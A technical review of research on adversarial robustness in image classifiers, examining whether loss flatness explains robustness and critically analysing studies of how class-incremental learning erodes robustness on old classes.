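In their main experiments, Walter and colleagues multiplied the last-layer weights of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 by factors from 0.25 to 50 and tracked the loss along the path of a weak 25-step attack. The loss rose steadily from the first step with a factor of 0.5, but with a factor of 50 it stayed almost constant at first and then rose sharply. The flat stretch was longer for images with a low κ, as their theory predicts. But rescaling the logits doesn't change the network's decisions, so every scaled copy has the same adversarial examples. Unlike CURE, rescaling changes only the flatness at the images and doesn't make the network more robust.

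They also measured κ during a stronger attack, with ten steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255. κ peaked at the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero as the network became confident in the wrong class. They call these flat regions around adversarial examples the Uncanny Valley, and report consistent results for three other architectures and for CIFAR-100. The pattern follows from the formula for κ, because p_i(1 − p_i) is largest when p_i is 1/2 and approaches zero when the network assigns nearly all the probability to one class, correct or not.

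In these regions, the loss for the true label can have low input curvature and still be steep. The input curvature also shrinks when the model is confident, but the slope depends on the prediction error p − y, which has a length of about 1.4 when the model is certain of a wrong class. The loss is flat in both slope and curvature only when measured against the class the model now predicts.

### Flattening the wrong loss

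Chen and colleagues built a training method called SEP to flatten a different function of the image, the explanation loss. An attacker lowers this loss to make a network's saliency map look like a chosen one. SEP reduced robustness to attacks on the explanation and left robustness to attacks on the classification unchanged.

The classification result is not surprising, because an attacker who wants to change the predicted class has to raise the cross-entropy, and SEP flattened a different loss. The fall in explanation robustness is more puzzling. One possible reason is that flatness limits how far a loss can move but not where it starts, and the starting level works like the margin in classification. In Chen and colleagues' earlier measurements, the attack lowered the explanation loss from 10.4 to 6.2 in a network without adversarial training, and from 18.6 to 11.6 in the network with the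 heaviest TRADES penalty (both in units of 10⁻⁷). They count the TRADES network as more robust because its loss ends higher, even though the attack moved it further.

The study is therefore not evidence against a link between a flat cross-entropy and robust classification. Chen and colleagues accept that link and start from it.

### What connects the weights and the inputs

If low curvature in weight space came with low curvature in input space, the large literature on flat minima would bear directly on adversarial robustness. The best evidence for some connection comes from Stutz and colleagues, who measured how much the robust loss rises when the weights shift. Their average-case measure shifts each layer's weights in a random direction by up to half of that layer's norm. Across many models trained on CIFAR-10, this rise correlated at 0.85 with the robust loss on test images, so flatter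 models tended to be more robust. The correlation was only 0.54 when they searched for the worst weight shift instead. They found no correlation between robustness and the largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian, and they do not expect flatness of the clean loss to correlate with robustness either.

Some of their models show what this flatness goes with. The rise in robust loss below is for the final weights, and the last column is for training stopped at the best point:

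| Training | Average rise in robust loss | Robust accuracy, final | Robust accuracy, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1.21 | 37.2% | 45.4% |
| TRADES | 0.57 | 43.3% | 46.6% |
| With adversarial weight shifts | 0.35 | 45.7% | 46.4% |
| With extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| With Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 41.4% | 43.1% |

Two of these methods are designed to flatten the loss in weight space. Training with adversarial weight shifts uses the worst nearby weights as well as the worst nearby images, and Entropy-SGD is an optimiser that favours wide valleys in the loss. Both beat plain adversarial training when training ran to the end. But with early stopping, the advantage of adversarial weight shifts shrank from 8.5 points to 1, and Entropy-SGD was 2.3 points worse than plain adversarial training. In these experiments, weight-space flatness seems to have protected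 networks mainly from robust overfitting. Stutz and colleagues also find that robust overfitting is weaker in flatter models, but they credit flatness with narrowing the gap between training and test robustness as well.

The loss landscapes in weight space and input space are linked exactly, but only for one image at a time. If an attack changes an image's features from φ to φ + d, adding the matrix Wdφᵀ/‖φ‖² to W and leaving the image unchanged produces the same logits. On any other image, the new weights generally don't produce the change an attacker would choose. An attacker can choose a different change for each image, whereas a change in the weights affects all images at once. A loss that is flat in weight space on average over a dataset therefore gives no guarantee for a particular image.

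The model's confidence also links the loss landscapes in input space and weight space. Away from the kinks, the input Hessian of a ReLU network is JᵀSJ, where S = diag(p) − ppᵀ and J is the Jacobian of the logits. The Hessian with respect to the last layer's weights is S ⊗ φφᵀ, the matrix made by multiplying each entry of S by φφᵀ. As the model becomes more confident, S shrinks and the curvature falls in both landscapes. This can make them look related even when the network's robustness has not changed. The landscapes can also diverge, because the input Hessian depends on J while the weight Hessian depends on φ, as in the one-weight model in the first section.

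Walter and colleagues show that in ReLU networks all this curvature comes from the output layer and passes back through the earlier layers. They note that this does not hold for transformers, whose attention layers can add their own curvature.

### When flatness is informative

An older theorem by Hein and Andriushchenko, which Mustafa and colleagues extend to curvature, shows what a measurement of flatness needs to include. Let f be the gap between the logit of the true class and that of the only other class, with f(x) > 0. Let G be the largest norm of the gradient of f anywhere within a distance R of the image. Every change that fools the model then has a length of at least

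min{ R, f(x)/G }

In the rescaling example, f(x) is s and G is 2s. With a large enough R, the bound is 0.5 for every s, which is exactly the distance to the boundary. The slope of the cross-entropy was off by a factor of hundreds in the same example.

The requirement that f(x) is positive means that the model must classify the image correctly, which excludes the Uncanny Valley.

The gradient has to be small throughout a neighbourhood at least as large as the attacker's limit. A small gradient at the image is enough only if the function is known to be close to linear across that neighbourhood. The theorem also requires f to be smooth, so it does not apply to the network that rounds its inputs.

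Nobody can compute G exactly for a deep network, so researchers use gradients to search for the steepest or most curved point. Gradient masking can mislead this search just as it misleads PGD. An estimate of flatness therefore needs support from attacks that don't share this weakness, such as Square Attack or a gradient attack on a loss that ignores the scale of the logits. Models trained with CURE and LLR stayed robust against both. Atzmon and colleagues' model looked almost perfectly flat but lost about half its accuracy under such attacks.

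## Evidence that training on new classes changes the loss around old ones

The cleanest test would be to measure the slope and curvature of the loss around old images that a model still classifies correctly, before and after it learns new classes. No one appears to have published this test. Cho and colleagues have come closest, but they measured different things in the two versions of their study, and neither set of measurements settles the question.

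### Rising curves in the preprint

In the preprint version of *Class Incremental Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, Cho, Lee and Kim (2023) combined adversarial training with six existing incremental-learning methods, all of which keep a rehearsal buffer. They used split CIFAR-100, which divides the hundred classes into ten tasks of ten. After each task, they measured the slope of the loss and estimated its curvature by comparing the gradient at the image with the gradient a small step away. Both slope and curvature kept rising for all six methods as the models learned more tasks, though at different rates.

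These curves measure slope and curvature, so they bear directly on flatness, but it is unclear which images they describe. Cho and colleagues write in their introduction that flatness for the past task diminishes. In the methods section, however, they write that they used test data from task t after training on task t, which would be the task the model has just learned. The figure caption names the dataset but not the tasks.

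If the curves follow the newest task, each point comes from different images. A rise would then mean that the model ends each successive task with a less flat loss around that task's classes. This isn't forgetting, and it could happen because the model has to choose among more classes each time and gets more of the new images wrong.

The curves could also average over the test images of every task so far. This seems more likely, because Cho and colleagues use the accuracy curves in the same figure to show that robustness on old tasks declines, and those curves must include old images. In that case, a rise comes partly from forgotten tasks making up a growing share of the average. If the average slope is 1 on the newest task and 3 on every task the model has forgotten, the overall average is 1 after one task, 2 after two, 2.6 after five and 2.8 after ten. The curve keeps rising, although the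 slope around any given image changes only once. Part of the difference between 1 and 3 could also come from wrong predictions alone, since the slope of the cross-entropy grows with the prediction error.

The curvature curve is a little harder to attribute to forgetting alone, because in the two-class example used earlier, a model that goes from confidently right to confidently wrong ends with the same curvature it started with. But a finite difference that crosses a kink also depends on the prediction error, so forgetting could raise this curve too. The size of the measured values is hard to interpret in any case, because the preprint describes its step, h, only as sufficiently small and of the same dimension as the image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, whom the preprint cites for the estimate, chose the direction and length of their step carefully.

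### Gradient Forgetting and Hessian Forgetting

When the AAAI conference published the study in April 2025, under the title *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*, Cho and colleagues had replaced the curves with two new measures. Let f_i be the model just after task i, f_T the model after the last task, and D_i the test images of task i. Then

GF = the average over tasks i = 1, …, T − 1 and images in D_i of ‖∇f_T(x) − ∇f_i(x)‖

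HF = the average over the same tasks and images of ‖H_T(x) − H_i(x)‖_F

Gradient Forgetting (GF) and Hessian Forgetting (HF) both compare two models on the same images from old classes, which clears up the confusion about data.

Cho and colleagues trained ResNet-18s against 10-step PGD with a random start, a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. They trained for 50 epochs per task on split CIFAR-10 and 100 on split CIFAR-100. They reported GF and HF for methods that keep no buffer.

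To measure lost robustness, they used robust backward transfer:

R-BWT = the average over tasks t = 1, …, T − 1 of (RA_T,t − RA_t,t)

RA_i,j is the accuracy on task j under 20-step PGD after the model has learned task i. An R-BWT of −50 means that robust accuracy on old tasks fell by an average of 50 percentage points between when the model learned each task and the end of training.

On split CIFAR-10 without a buffer, the results were:

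| Training | GF | HF | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | R-BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 1.641 | 2.184 | 18.98% | 16.30% | −72.36 |
| TRADES | 1.648 | 2.167 | 18.26% | 15.83% | −70.45 |
| MART | 1.603 | 2.409 | 18.78% | 16.37% | −73.53 |
| ARD | 1.802 | 2.190 | 19.03% | 16.33% | −72.81 |
| RSLAD | 1.808 | 2.195 | 18.84% | 16.10% | −71.80 |
| AdaAD | 1.827 | 2.114 | 18.89% | 16.19% | −71.90 |
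| LwF | 1.553 | 2.003 | 18.98% | 16.31% | −72.66 |
| LwF-MC | 0.994 | 1.204 | 40.24% | 15.85% | −34.05 |
| EWC | 1.834 | 2.841 | 18.08% | 8.47% | −58.98 |
| SI | 1.578 | 2.119 | 18.40% | 15.54% | −67.78 |
| FLAIR without its flatness term | 0.964 | 1.139 | 40.24% | 16.60% | −28.41 |

ARD, RSLAD and AdaAD distil robustness from one model into another, with the previous task's model as the teacher. LwF (Learning without Forgetting) is the simplest form of distillation, and LwF-MC uses a separate yes-or-no loss for each class. EWC (elastic weight consolidation) and SI (synaptic intelligence) penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. FLAIR is Cho and colleagues' own method. The last FLAIR row omits the term meant to preserve flatness, leaving mostly a more careful kind of distillation.

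Cho and colleagues conclude that all the baselines suffer from "flatness forgetting", their name for the disappearance of a flat loss around old tasks. In the preprint's abstract, they presented this as the cause of the loss of robustness, but in the AAAI version they only hypothesise a link.

### What a distance between gradients can show

GF and HF measure how much the gradient and the Hessian have changed, not how flat the loss is. For example, if the gradient for a two-pixel image is (1, 0) after the first task and (0, 1) at the end, GF is 1.41, although the loss is equally steep both times and only the direction in which it rises has changed. If the gradient goes from (1, 0) to (0, 0), GF is 1 and the loss has become flatter. If the gradient stays at (5, 0), GF is 0 even though the loss was never flat.

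The triangle inequality shows how much GF does establish:

| ‖∇f_T‖ − ‖∇f_i‖ | ≤ ‖∇f_T − ∇f_i‖ ≤ ‖∇f_T‖ + ‖∇f_i‖

So the average slope around old images cannot have changed by more than GF. A low GF is good evidence that the slope stayed about the same. If GF is high, the slope may have risen, but it need not have. Plain adversarial training has a GF of 1.641, so the average slopes at the two stages add up to at least 1.641. Unrelated gradients in 3,072 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so if the gradients at the two stages were unrelated, an unchanged slope of 1.16 would produce this GF.

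The same inequality applies to HF, and it makes the two versions of the study hard to reconcile. On split CIFAR-100, HF is at most 2.629 for any baseline, so the average size of the Hessian changed by no more than that. The preprint plots its curvature curves on an axis that runs to 50. This suggests that the two versions put curvature on different scales or took derivatives of different functions. The results don't contradict each other, though, because one version covers methods with a buffer and the other covers methods without one.

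There is a further ambiguity about the function. Cho and colleagues write ∇f in the definition of GF, where f is their symbol for the model and the model returns a list of class scores. The text around the definition talks about the flatness of the loss. The choice matters a good deal:

- If GF uses the loss, it includes the prediction error. In the earlier two-class example, going from confidently right to confidently wrong would give a GF of 0.91 with no change in how the logits respond to the pixels.
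- If GF uses the logits, wrong predictions do not inflate it directly. But it then counts anything that training adds to all the logits equally, which has no effect on the loss, and it grows when the logits get larger overall.

Cho and colleagues' table also lacks a baseline GF from a network that has forgotten nothing. After the first task of split CIFAR-10, the model distinguishes two classes, and by the end it is supposed to distinguish ten. Its gradients around the first two classes should change, because it now has to tell an aeroplane from a bird and a ship as well as from a car. A network trained on all ten classes at once would therefore have a GF above zero when compared with the two-class model, even with no forgetting. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the 1.641 is forgetting and how much is ordinary learning.

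### Why 20% is a ceiling

The robust accuracies in the table also need to be interpreted carefully. Cho and colleagues keep the CIFAR-10 classes in their original order, so the last task consists of ships and trucks, and a model that recognizes only those two classes can score at most 20%. On split CIFAR-100, where the last task has ten of the hundred classes, the limit is 10%.

Plain adversarial training ends with a clean accuracy of 18.98% and a PGD accuracy of 16.30%. If all its correct answers are ships and trucks, which make up a fifth of the test images, the model gets 94.9% of those images right, and 81.5% under attack. So it is very robust on the newest classes, although its task is easier than an ordinary ten-class network's, since the attacker has to turn a ship into a truck or the reverse. It has no robustness on the other eight classes because it no longer recognises them. Cho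 and colleagues found the same thing on the first task of split CIFAR-100, where both clean and robust accuracy collapsed completely for nearly all the baselines once training moved on.

An R-BWT of −72.36 therefore mostly measures plain forgetting. The same is true for every baseline in the table except LwF-MC, since all the others have a clean accuracy below 20%.

R-BWT would be negative even for a very good model, because it compares robust accuracy at the end, when the model chooses among ten classes, with robust accuracy just after each task, when it had fewer to choose from. If plain adversarial training kept no robust accuracy on old tasks at the end, it had about 72% on each task just after learning it. Networks that see all ten classes from the start reach something like 50%. A model that learned in stages and went from 72% to 50% on every old task would have forgotten nothing important,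 but its R-BWT would still be about −22.

A model can also get a better R-BWT by learning less in the first place. Cho and colleagues ran TRADES with a buffer of 2,000 images on split CIFAR-100 and reduced the weight of its penalty from 6 to 1. R-BWT improved by about eight points, from −39.16 to −31.07, because robust accuracy measured just after each task fell by about the same amount, from 44.35% to 36.25%. Final robust accuracy fell slightly, from 8.84% to 8.29%.

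### Do the methods that change most also forget most?

If changes in the input gradients and Hessians caused the loss of robustness, methods with a high GF and HF should have a more negative R-BWT. LwF-MC fits this well, with by far the lowest GF and HF of the ten baselines and the least negative R-BWT.

EWC does not fit. It has the highest HF on split CIFAR-10 and the highest GF, but its R-BWT of −58.98 is 13 points better than that of plain adversarial training. Some of this is the effect just described. From its final accuracy of 8.47%, one can work out that its robust accuracy just after each old task averaged between 59% and 70%, compared with at least 72% for plain adversarial training. On split CIFAR-100 the mismatch is starker:

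| Training, split CIFAR-100 | GF | HF | PGD accuracy | R-BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 1.832 | 2.475 | 4.82% | −39.54 |
| LwF-MC | 0.895 | 1.052 | 8.16% | −19.68 |
| EWC | 1.745 | 2.629 | 2.78% | −19.74 |

EWC and LwF-MC have nearly the same R-BWT, although the Hessian changed 2.5 times as much with EWC. EWC was the only baseline that kept some accuracy on the first task.

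Across all ten baselines, the rank correlation between forgetting (R-BWT with its sign reversed) and GF is −0.01 on split CIFAR-10 and 0.28 on split CIFAR-100. For HF, it is 0.24 and 0.10, respectively. With ten methods, a rank correlation needs to be around 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so chance could explain all four.

That is weak evidence for or against the hypothesis. Eight of the ten baselines have an R-BWT between −67 and −74 on split CIFAR-10. These eight have almost entirely forgotten the old classes, so their order mainly reflects how robust they were before they forgot. That makes them a poor test of whether flatness explains the differences between them.

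Lower HF doesn't consistently accompany higher final robust accuracy. LwF-MC halves HF relative to plain adversarial training on both datasets, but its robust accuracy is higher on split CIFAR-100 (8.16% against 4.82%) and slightly lower on split CIFAR-10.

### Models that remember the classes but lose the robustness

Models that still recognise old classes are more informative, because if such a model becomes easy to attack, forgetting alone cannot explain it. The most striking example in Cho and colleagues' results is LwF-MC, a distillation method, on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Without a buffer, it ends with 58.02% clean accuracy and only 5.01% accuracy under PGD, while plain adversarial training ends with 19.10% and 10.72%. LwF-MC therefore classifies about three times as many clean images correctly, but only about half as many under attack. We would expect this if the loss around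 remembered images had become steeper, but the GF and HF table covers only the two CIFAR datasets, so it cannot confirm this for SVHN.

Methods with a buffer show a similar split. These are some of the results on split CIFAR-10 with 2,000 stored images:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | R-BWT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.73% | 24.34% | −59.35 |
| ER-ACE | 62.93% | 20.17% | −23.05 |
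| iCaRL | 57.78% | 27.29% | −13.51 |
| LUCIR | 62.90% | 29.23% | −30.71 |

ER-ACE computes the loss for new images over only the classes in the current batch, which keeps those images from lowering the logits of absent old classes. Its clean accuracy is ten points higher than that of plain adversarial training, but its robust accuracy is four points lower. iCaRL combines a buffer with the same yes-or-no distillation as LwF-MC, while LUCIR distils the network's features. LUCIR forgets more than twice as much as iCaRL as measured by R-BWT but still ends up more robust, which again shows that R-BWT can be a poor guide to final robustness.

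GF and HF are missing for all of these buffered methods, and the preprint's slope and curvature curves cover only buffered methods. No baseline has both kinds of measurement, so we can't check whether a method with a high GF also has a rising slope.

In the preprint, Cho and colleagues report the falls in both clean and robust accuracy, which helps to separate the loss of robustness from the loss of recognition. They trained a model on split CIFAR-100 with a buffer of 2,000 images and adversarial distillation. Averaged over the nine older tasks, clean accuracy fell by 34.28 points and robust accuracy by 21.49. The model finished at 34.18% clean accuracy and 10.62% accuracy under PGD.

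Clean accuracy on the old tasks fell by more percentage points than robust accuracy, but it started higher, and robust accuracy lost a larger share of its starting value. Because the ten tasks have equally many test images, the final accuracies limit what the starting values could have been. Whatever the model scored on the last task, its clean accuracy on old tasks must have been between 61% and 72% when it had just learned them, so it lost between 47% and 56% of that accuracy. Its robust accuracy must have started between 22% and 33%, and it lost at least 64% of that.

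A less flat loss could cause this, but a shrinking margin would have much the same effect. An image needs a larger margin to be robust than to be classified correctly. If training on new classes reduced every old image's margin by the same amount, then for most plausible distributions of margins, a larger share of the robust images would lose their robustness than of the correctly classified images would become misclassified. Distinguishing the two explanations would require the logit gap and its gradient for each old image, and the study has neither.

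The numbers for individual methods also depend a lot on training details. For adapted iCaRL on split CIFAR-10 with 2,000 stored images, R-BWT is −23.15 in the preprint and −13.51 in the AAAI version. Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the difference, because when Cho and colleagues ran FLAIR without a buffer on four random seeds, its R-BWT stayed between −21.36 and −22.94.

### Looking at the loss directly

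Cho and colleagues also plotted the cross-entropy loss as the image moves along an adversarial direction and a random one, at the start of a task and after the model has learned it. The main figure compares adapted iCaRL with FLAIR, and the appendix adds other baselines. They judge from these plots that FLAIR keeps the loss flat better than the other methods.

Plots of the loss before and after a task are in one respect the best evidence in the study, because they show whether the surface became steeper, which GF cannot do. They also don't depend on what ∇f means. Their axes run from −16 to 16, so they show the loss well beyond the image, whereas a gradient taken at the image might miss a steep rise a short distance away.

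But the plots come without a measure of how typical they are, and the captions leave out how the images were chosen and whether the model still classifies them correctly. The last omission matters most, because forgetting an image can make the loss around it look steep in a plot, just as it raises the measured slope.

### Evidence from other groups

Bai, Chen and colleagues had already studied the robustness of incremental learners in *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* (2023). Cho and colleagues describe that paper's method, TABA (task-aware boundary augmentation), as adversarial training with a buffer and distillation, much like adapted iCaRL, plus extra training images. TABA makes these by selecting images near the decision boundary from both the buffer and the new task, and averaging pairs of them with Mixup, a standard technique. It selects images near the boundary because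 an attacker can most easily push them across it.

The two groups' results for split CIFAR-10 with 2,000 stored images are quite far apart:

| Method | Who ran it | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted iCaRL | Bai and colleagues | 60.36% | 16.71% |
| Adapted iCaRL | Cho and colleagues | 57.78% | 25.87% |
| TABA | Bai and colleagues | 65.97% | 19.74% |
| TABA, blending weight 0.5 | Cho and colleagues | 40.48% | 18.45% |
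| TABA, blending weight 0 | Cho and colleagues | 59.94% | 24.18% |

Bai and colleagues found that TABA improved on iCaRL by 3 points under AutoAttack. Cho and colleagues found it nearly 2 points worse than iCaRL, and it worked best with the blending weight close to 0, where it has almost no effect. They had to write their own implementation because Bai and colleagues had not released code or full training details. Cho and colleagues' experiments confirm that robust accuracy is low after learning in stages, but the two groups' results for what should be the same iCaRL baseline differ by 9 points, which is more than most of the differences between methods. All these results are accuracies, which measure how often attacks succeed but not whether an image's margin has shrunk, its slope has grown or the loss has started to bend.

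*Adversarial Robust Memory Based Continual Learner* (2025) considers robustness in both the class-incremental and task-incremental settings. In the task-incremental setting, the model is given each image's task at test time and chooses only among that task's classes. This setting could be useful for studying flatness because it removes competition from newer classes. If an old image becomes easy to attack there, the cause can't be a loss of margin to those classes.

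#### Updates without new classes

A model can lose robustness on particular images without learning any new classes. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues studied the effects of replacing a robust image classifier with a newer and better one. They compute a new attack against each model and call an image a robustness negative flip if the attacks find an adversarial example for it against the new model but not against the old one.

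An average can hide such flips. Suppose the old model withstands attack on 500 of 1,000 images and the new one on 550. If only 450 images are in both groups, 50 previously safe images have become vulnerable even though the overall score improved. Angioni and colleagues report that this happens with state-of-the-art robust classifiers.

They also count ordinary negative flips, images that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong even without an attack. Very few images flipped in both ways, so the new model still recognised nearly all the newly vulnerable images. In the buffer-free experiments of Cho and colleagues, the new model must misclassify most of the newly vulnerable images even without an attack, since their models had stopped recognising the old classes. Counting both kinds of flip after every task would be an easy way to measure how much robustness a model loses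 on images it still gets right.

Even that wouldn't measure flatness, because a flip means only that the decision boundary has come within the attacker's reach of the image. The flips that Angioni and colleagues observed came from replacing one network with another, so some change in which images are safe is normal even when no classes are added.

#### Old attacks on new models

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* that adversarial examples made for one model often fail once the model has learned new classes, which they attribute to a large drift in the data. To keep attacks working after updates, they make the altered image resemble the attacker's chosen class more generally, instead of exploiting the quirks of one version of the model. When the number of classes grew ninefold, this method beat other attacks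 by 31.28% on average.

Liu and colleagues test whether an old attack still works, while robust accuracy depends on whether any attack within the limit works. Their results therefore don't show that learning new classes makes models safer. In the earlier example, the image's gradient turns from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Moving the image along the first pixel raised the old model's loss but, to first order, doesn't change the new model's loss. A new attack along the second pixel works as well on the new model as the old attack did on the old one.

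Their finding fits fairly well with the high GF values because both would follow if training on new classes changed the direction in which the loss rises around old images. Neither requires the loss to have become steeper.

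## Why training on new classes would remove flatness

Every weight update for a new class also changes how the network responds to old images, so the loss around those images is bound to change somewhat. It is less obvious why the loss should become steeper. Some explanations start with the slope, while others start with the margin. If the margin explanations are right, the steeper loss may only be a by-product, and preserving flatness would not address the cause.

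### Nothing holds the old gradients in place

Let g be the gradient ∇ₓL at an old image. If training changes the weights θ by a small amount dθ, then g changes by about

dg ≈ M dθ, with M = ∂²L/∂x∂θ

M is the matrix of mixed derivatives, with one row per colour value and one column per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss's derivative with respect to one colour value changes as one weight changes. Training on a new task changes the weights by dθ to lower the loss on new images. Without a buffer, old images don't appear in that objective, so nothing keeps M dθ small. A buffer constrains M dθ only at the stored images and others like them.

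Keeping the old answers fixed isn't enough to preserve flatness either. For example, a two-class model of two-pixel images with logit gap w·x and weights w = (1, 0) has a gap of 1 at the old image x = (1, 0). If a new task changes the weights to (1, 5), the gap at that image is still 1 and the loss is still 0.31. But the length of the gap's gradient grows from 1 to 5.1, and the distance to the decision boundary falls from 1 to 0.2. This could happen if the second pixel was blank in all the old images and the new classes differ in it.

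Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, derive a matching pair of conditions for a whole network. Let X^l be the inputs that layer l receives for a set of old images X, and let ΔW^l be the change in that layer's weights. The network's outputs for the old images stay the same if, at every layer,

X^l ΔW^l = 0

This also keeps the same ReLU units switched on. The gradients of the outputs with respect to the pixels stay the same too if, in addition,

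(∂X^l/∂X) ΔW^l = 0

The weight change in the two-pixel example meets the first condition but breaks the second, which is much stricter. In the first layer, X^l is the image, so ∂X^l/∂X is the identity matrix and the second condition holds only if that layer doesn't change. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since later layers could cancel the changes in earlier ones. However, ordinary training has no term that would make them do so. Ru and colleagues hypothesise that a network stays robust if the gradients smoothed by a defence remain stable while the network learns new tasks.

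This explains why the gradients change, but not why they get longer. One reason to expect longer gradients is that adversarial training has made them unusually short. In 3,072 dimensions, a change v unrelated to g is almost perpendicular to it, so the new gradient's length is about √(‖g‖² + ‖v‖²), which is always larger than ‖g‖. But the changes aren't random, because each new task also uses adversarial training. If old and new images share the same low-level filters, flattening the loss around trucks may help keep it flat around aeroplanes. We can't tell from the mixed-derivative argument which effect is larger.

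It does make a prediction that researchers can check. If the old gradients drift, old images should become easier to attack even when the model isn't allowed to answer with a new class. In *Adversarial Robust Memory Based Continual Learner*, Mi, Tang and colleagues tested adversarially trained ResNet-18s on split CIFAR-10 with all ten classes competing, and again with the model told the task, which left it two classes to choose from. The attack was 20-step PGD with a limit of 8/255:

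| Adversarial training with | Clean, ten classes | Attacked, ten classes | Clean, task known | Attacked, task known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes at once | 79.33% | 50.93% | 94.80% | 74.63% |
| Five tasks, no buffer | 19.34% | 15.65% | 65.33% | 27.71% |
| Five tasks, 200 stored images | 28.18% | 17.86% | 84.49% | 44.30% |
| Five tasks, 5,120 stored images | 61.88% | 27.28% | 91.24% | 56.59% |

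In the last row, telling the model which task each input belongs to brings its clean accuracy to within 4 points of the network trained on all classes at once, but its robust accuracy stays 18 points behind. Competition from newer classes can't explain that difference. The network has become less robust at distinguishing the two original classes, either because the loss is steeper or because the gap between their logits is smaller.

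The robust accuracies measured with the task known are probably too high. With 200 stored images, accuracy was 44.69% under AutoAttack, slightly higher than under PGD, although AutoAttack was the stronger attack when all ten classes were possible answers. This suggests that the attacks were computed over all ten classes and sometimes pushed an image towards a class outside its task, which could not be chosen when the task was known.

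### Attacked new images push old classes down

The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to each logit is p_i − y_i, so a training step lowers the logit of every wrong class in proportion to the probability the model assigns it.

Suppose the new classes are ships and trucks, and aeroplanes are an old class. For a clean photograph of a truck, the model assigns probabilities of 0.90 to truck, 0.05 to ship and 0.05 to aeroplane. An attack might lower truck to 0.25 and raise ship to 0.15 and aeroplane to 0.60. Training on the attacked image then pushes the aeroplane logit down twelve times as hard as training on the clean image. Mi and colleagues argue that this stronger push is why adversarial training speeds up forgetting.

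When a task begins, the model has only learned to give high scores to old classes, so the attack will probably push the truck toward one of them. Turning it into a ship, the other new class, would affect old classes less. Mi and colleagues measured larger gradients for attacked images than for clean ones throughout training, and report that the push on old classes is strongest early on. But they plot the size of the whole gradient, which includes the parts for the true class and the other new class. Adding up the probabilities that the model assigns to old classes when it sees attacked new images would measure this push more directly.

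Their accuracy figures are better evidence. They define forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks from its highest point to the end of training. With 200 stored images, switching from ordinary to adversarial training raised forgetting on clean images from 60.00 to 80.58 points when all ten classes competed, but only from 5.00 to 10.23 when the model was given each image's task. With 5,120 stored images, the corresponding increases were from 15.35 to 37.72 and from 0.71 to 2.56. Most of the extra forgetting therefore comes from competition between old and new classes, as expected if attacked new images push the old logits down.

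This push is hard to remove because it also teaches the network not to mistake an attacked truck for an aeroplane. ER-ACE removes it by leaving absent old classes out of the loss on new images. In the preprint by Cho and colleagues, with 200 stored images on split CIFAR-10, ER-ACE had a clean accuracy of 50.86%, against 28.64% for plain adversarial training, but a robust accuracy of only 14.38%, against 18.12%. Robust accuracy just after each task, which can be calculated from the final accuracies and R-BWT, averaged 35% with ER-ACE and 76% without it. With ER-ACE, the network remembered the old classes better but never became as robust on the new ones.

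Lowering the logits of old classes reduces the margin around old images without necessarily changing how the logits respond to changes in pixels. The measured loss would still become steeper because the prediction error grows.

### Do consistency penalties increase forgetting?

TRADES and MART both penalise differences between a model's predictions for clean and attacked images. Cho and colleagues suspect that a strong penalty of this kind on the current task makes it harder to retain earlier ones. Their preprint compares several settings on split CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored images:

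| Training | Robust accuracy just after each task | R-BWT | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, weight 6 | 44.35% | −39.16 | 8.84% |
| MART, weight 5 | 39.61% | −34.93 | 8.17% |
| MART, weight 1 | 38.72% | −34.23 | 7.91% |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 36.25% | −31.07 | 8.29% |
| PGD training | 30.34% | −21.73 | 10.78% |

The methods that learned new tasks best also forgot most, without exception. The penalty could have caused the forgetting, or every method could have ended up with about the same robustness on old tasks, with some having more to lose. Adding the first two columns gives a rough estimate of the robust accuracy that remains on old tasks, which is 5.2% for TRADES at both weights and between 4% and 5% for MART.

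PGD training keeps more robust accuracy on old tasks, 8.6%, but that row probably isn't plain PGD training. Its final robust accuracy and R-BWT are identical to those of adapted iCaRL in the preprint's main results, which suggests that it includes iCaRL's distillation. Adversarial training with only a buffer, also in the main results, has an R-BWT of −33.26 and a final robust accuracy of 8.35%, which implies about 38.3% just after each task. Both its R-BWT and its robust accuracy just after each task fall between those of MART and the weaker version of TRADES, and like them, it keeps about 5% on old tasks. So PGD training's advantage in this comparison may come from distillation rather than from the absence of a consistency penalty.

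Mi and colleagues compared TRADES with plain adversarial training on split CIFAR-10 and split CIFAR-100, using two buffer sizes for each. When the model had to choose among all classes, TRADES lost more robust accuracy on old tasks in three of the four comparisons. When the model was given each input's task, in all four comparisons TRADES lost less and ended with higher robust accuracy. If the TRADES penalty damaged robustness the network had already learned, TRADES should have done worse in this second setting too. Any harm the penalty does therefore seems to lie in the balance between old and new classes.

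### Small buffers and memorised images

By the last task of split CIFAR-10, a buffer of 200 images holds only 25 for each of the eight old classes. The *Supplementary Materials* to the paper by Mi and colleagues describe a training loop that draws one batch of new images and one batch of stored images at each step. If both batches contain 32 images, then over 50 epochs training uses each new image 50 times and each stored image about 2,500 times. With a buffer of 5,120 images, it uses each stored image about 98 times.

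A network could easily memorise images it has seen so often. The loss might then be flat around the stored aeroplanes but steep around other aeroplanes. Mi and colleagues make a related argument that overfitting to the few old images biases the direction of the gradients used to create training attacks, which makes adversarial training less effective. They call this gradient obfuscation.

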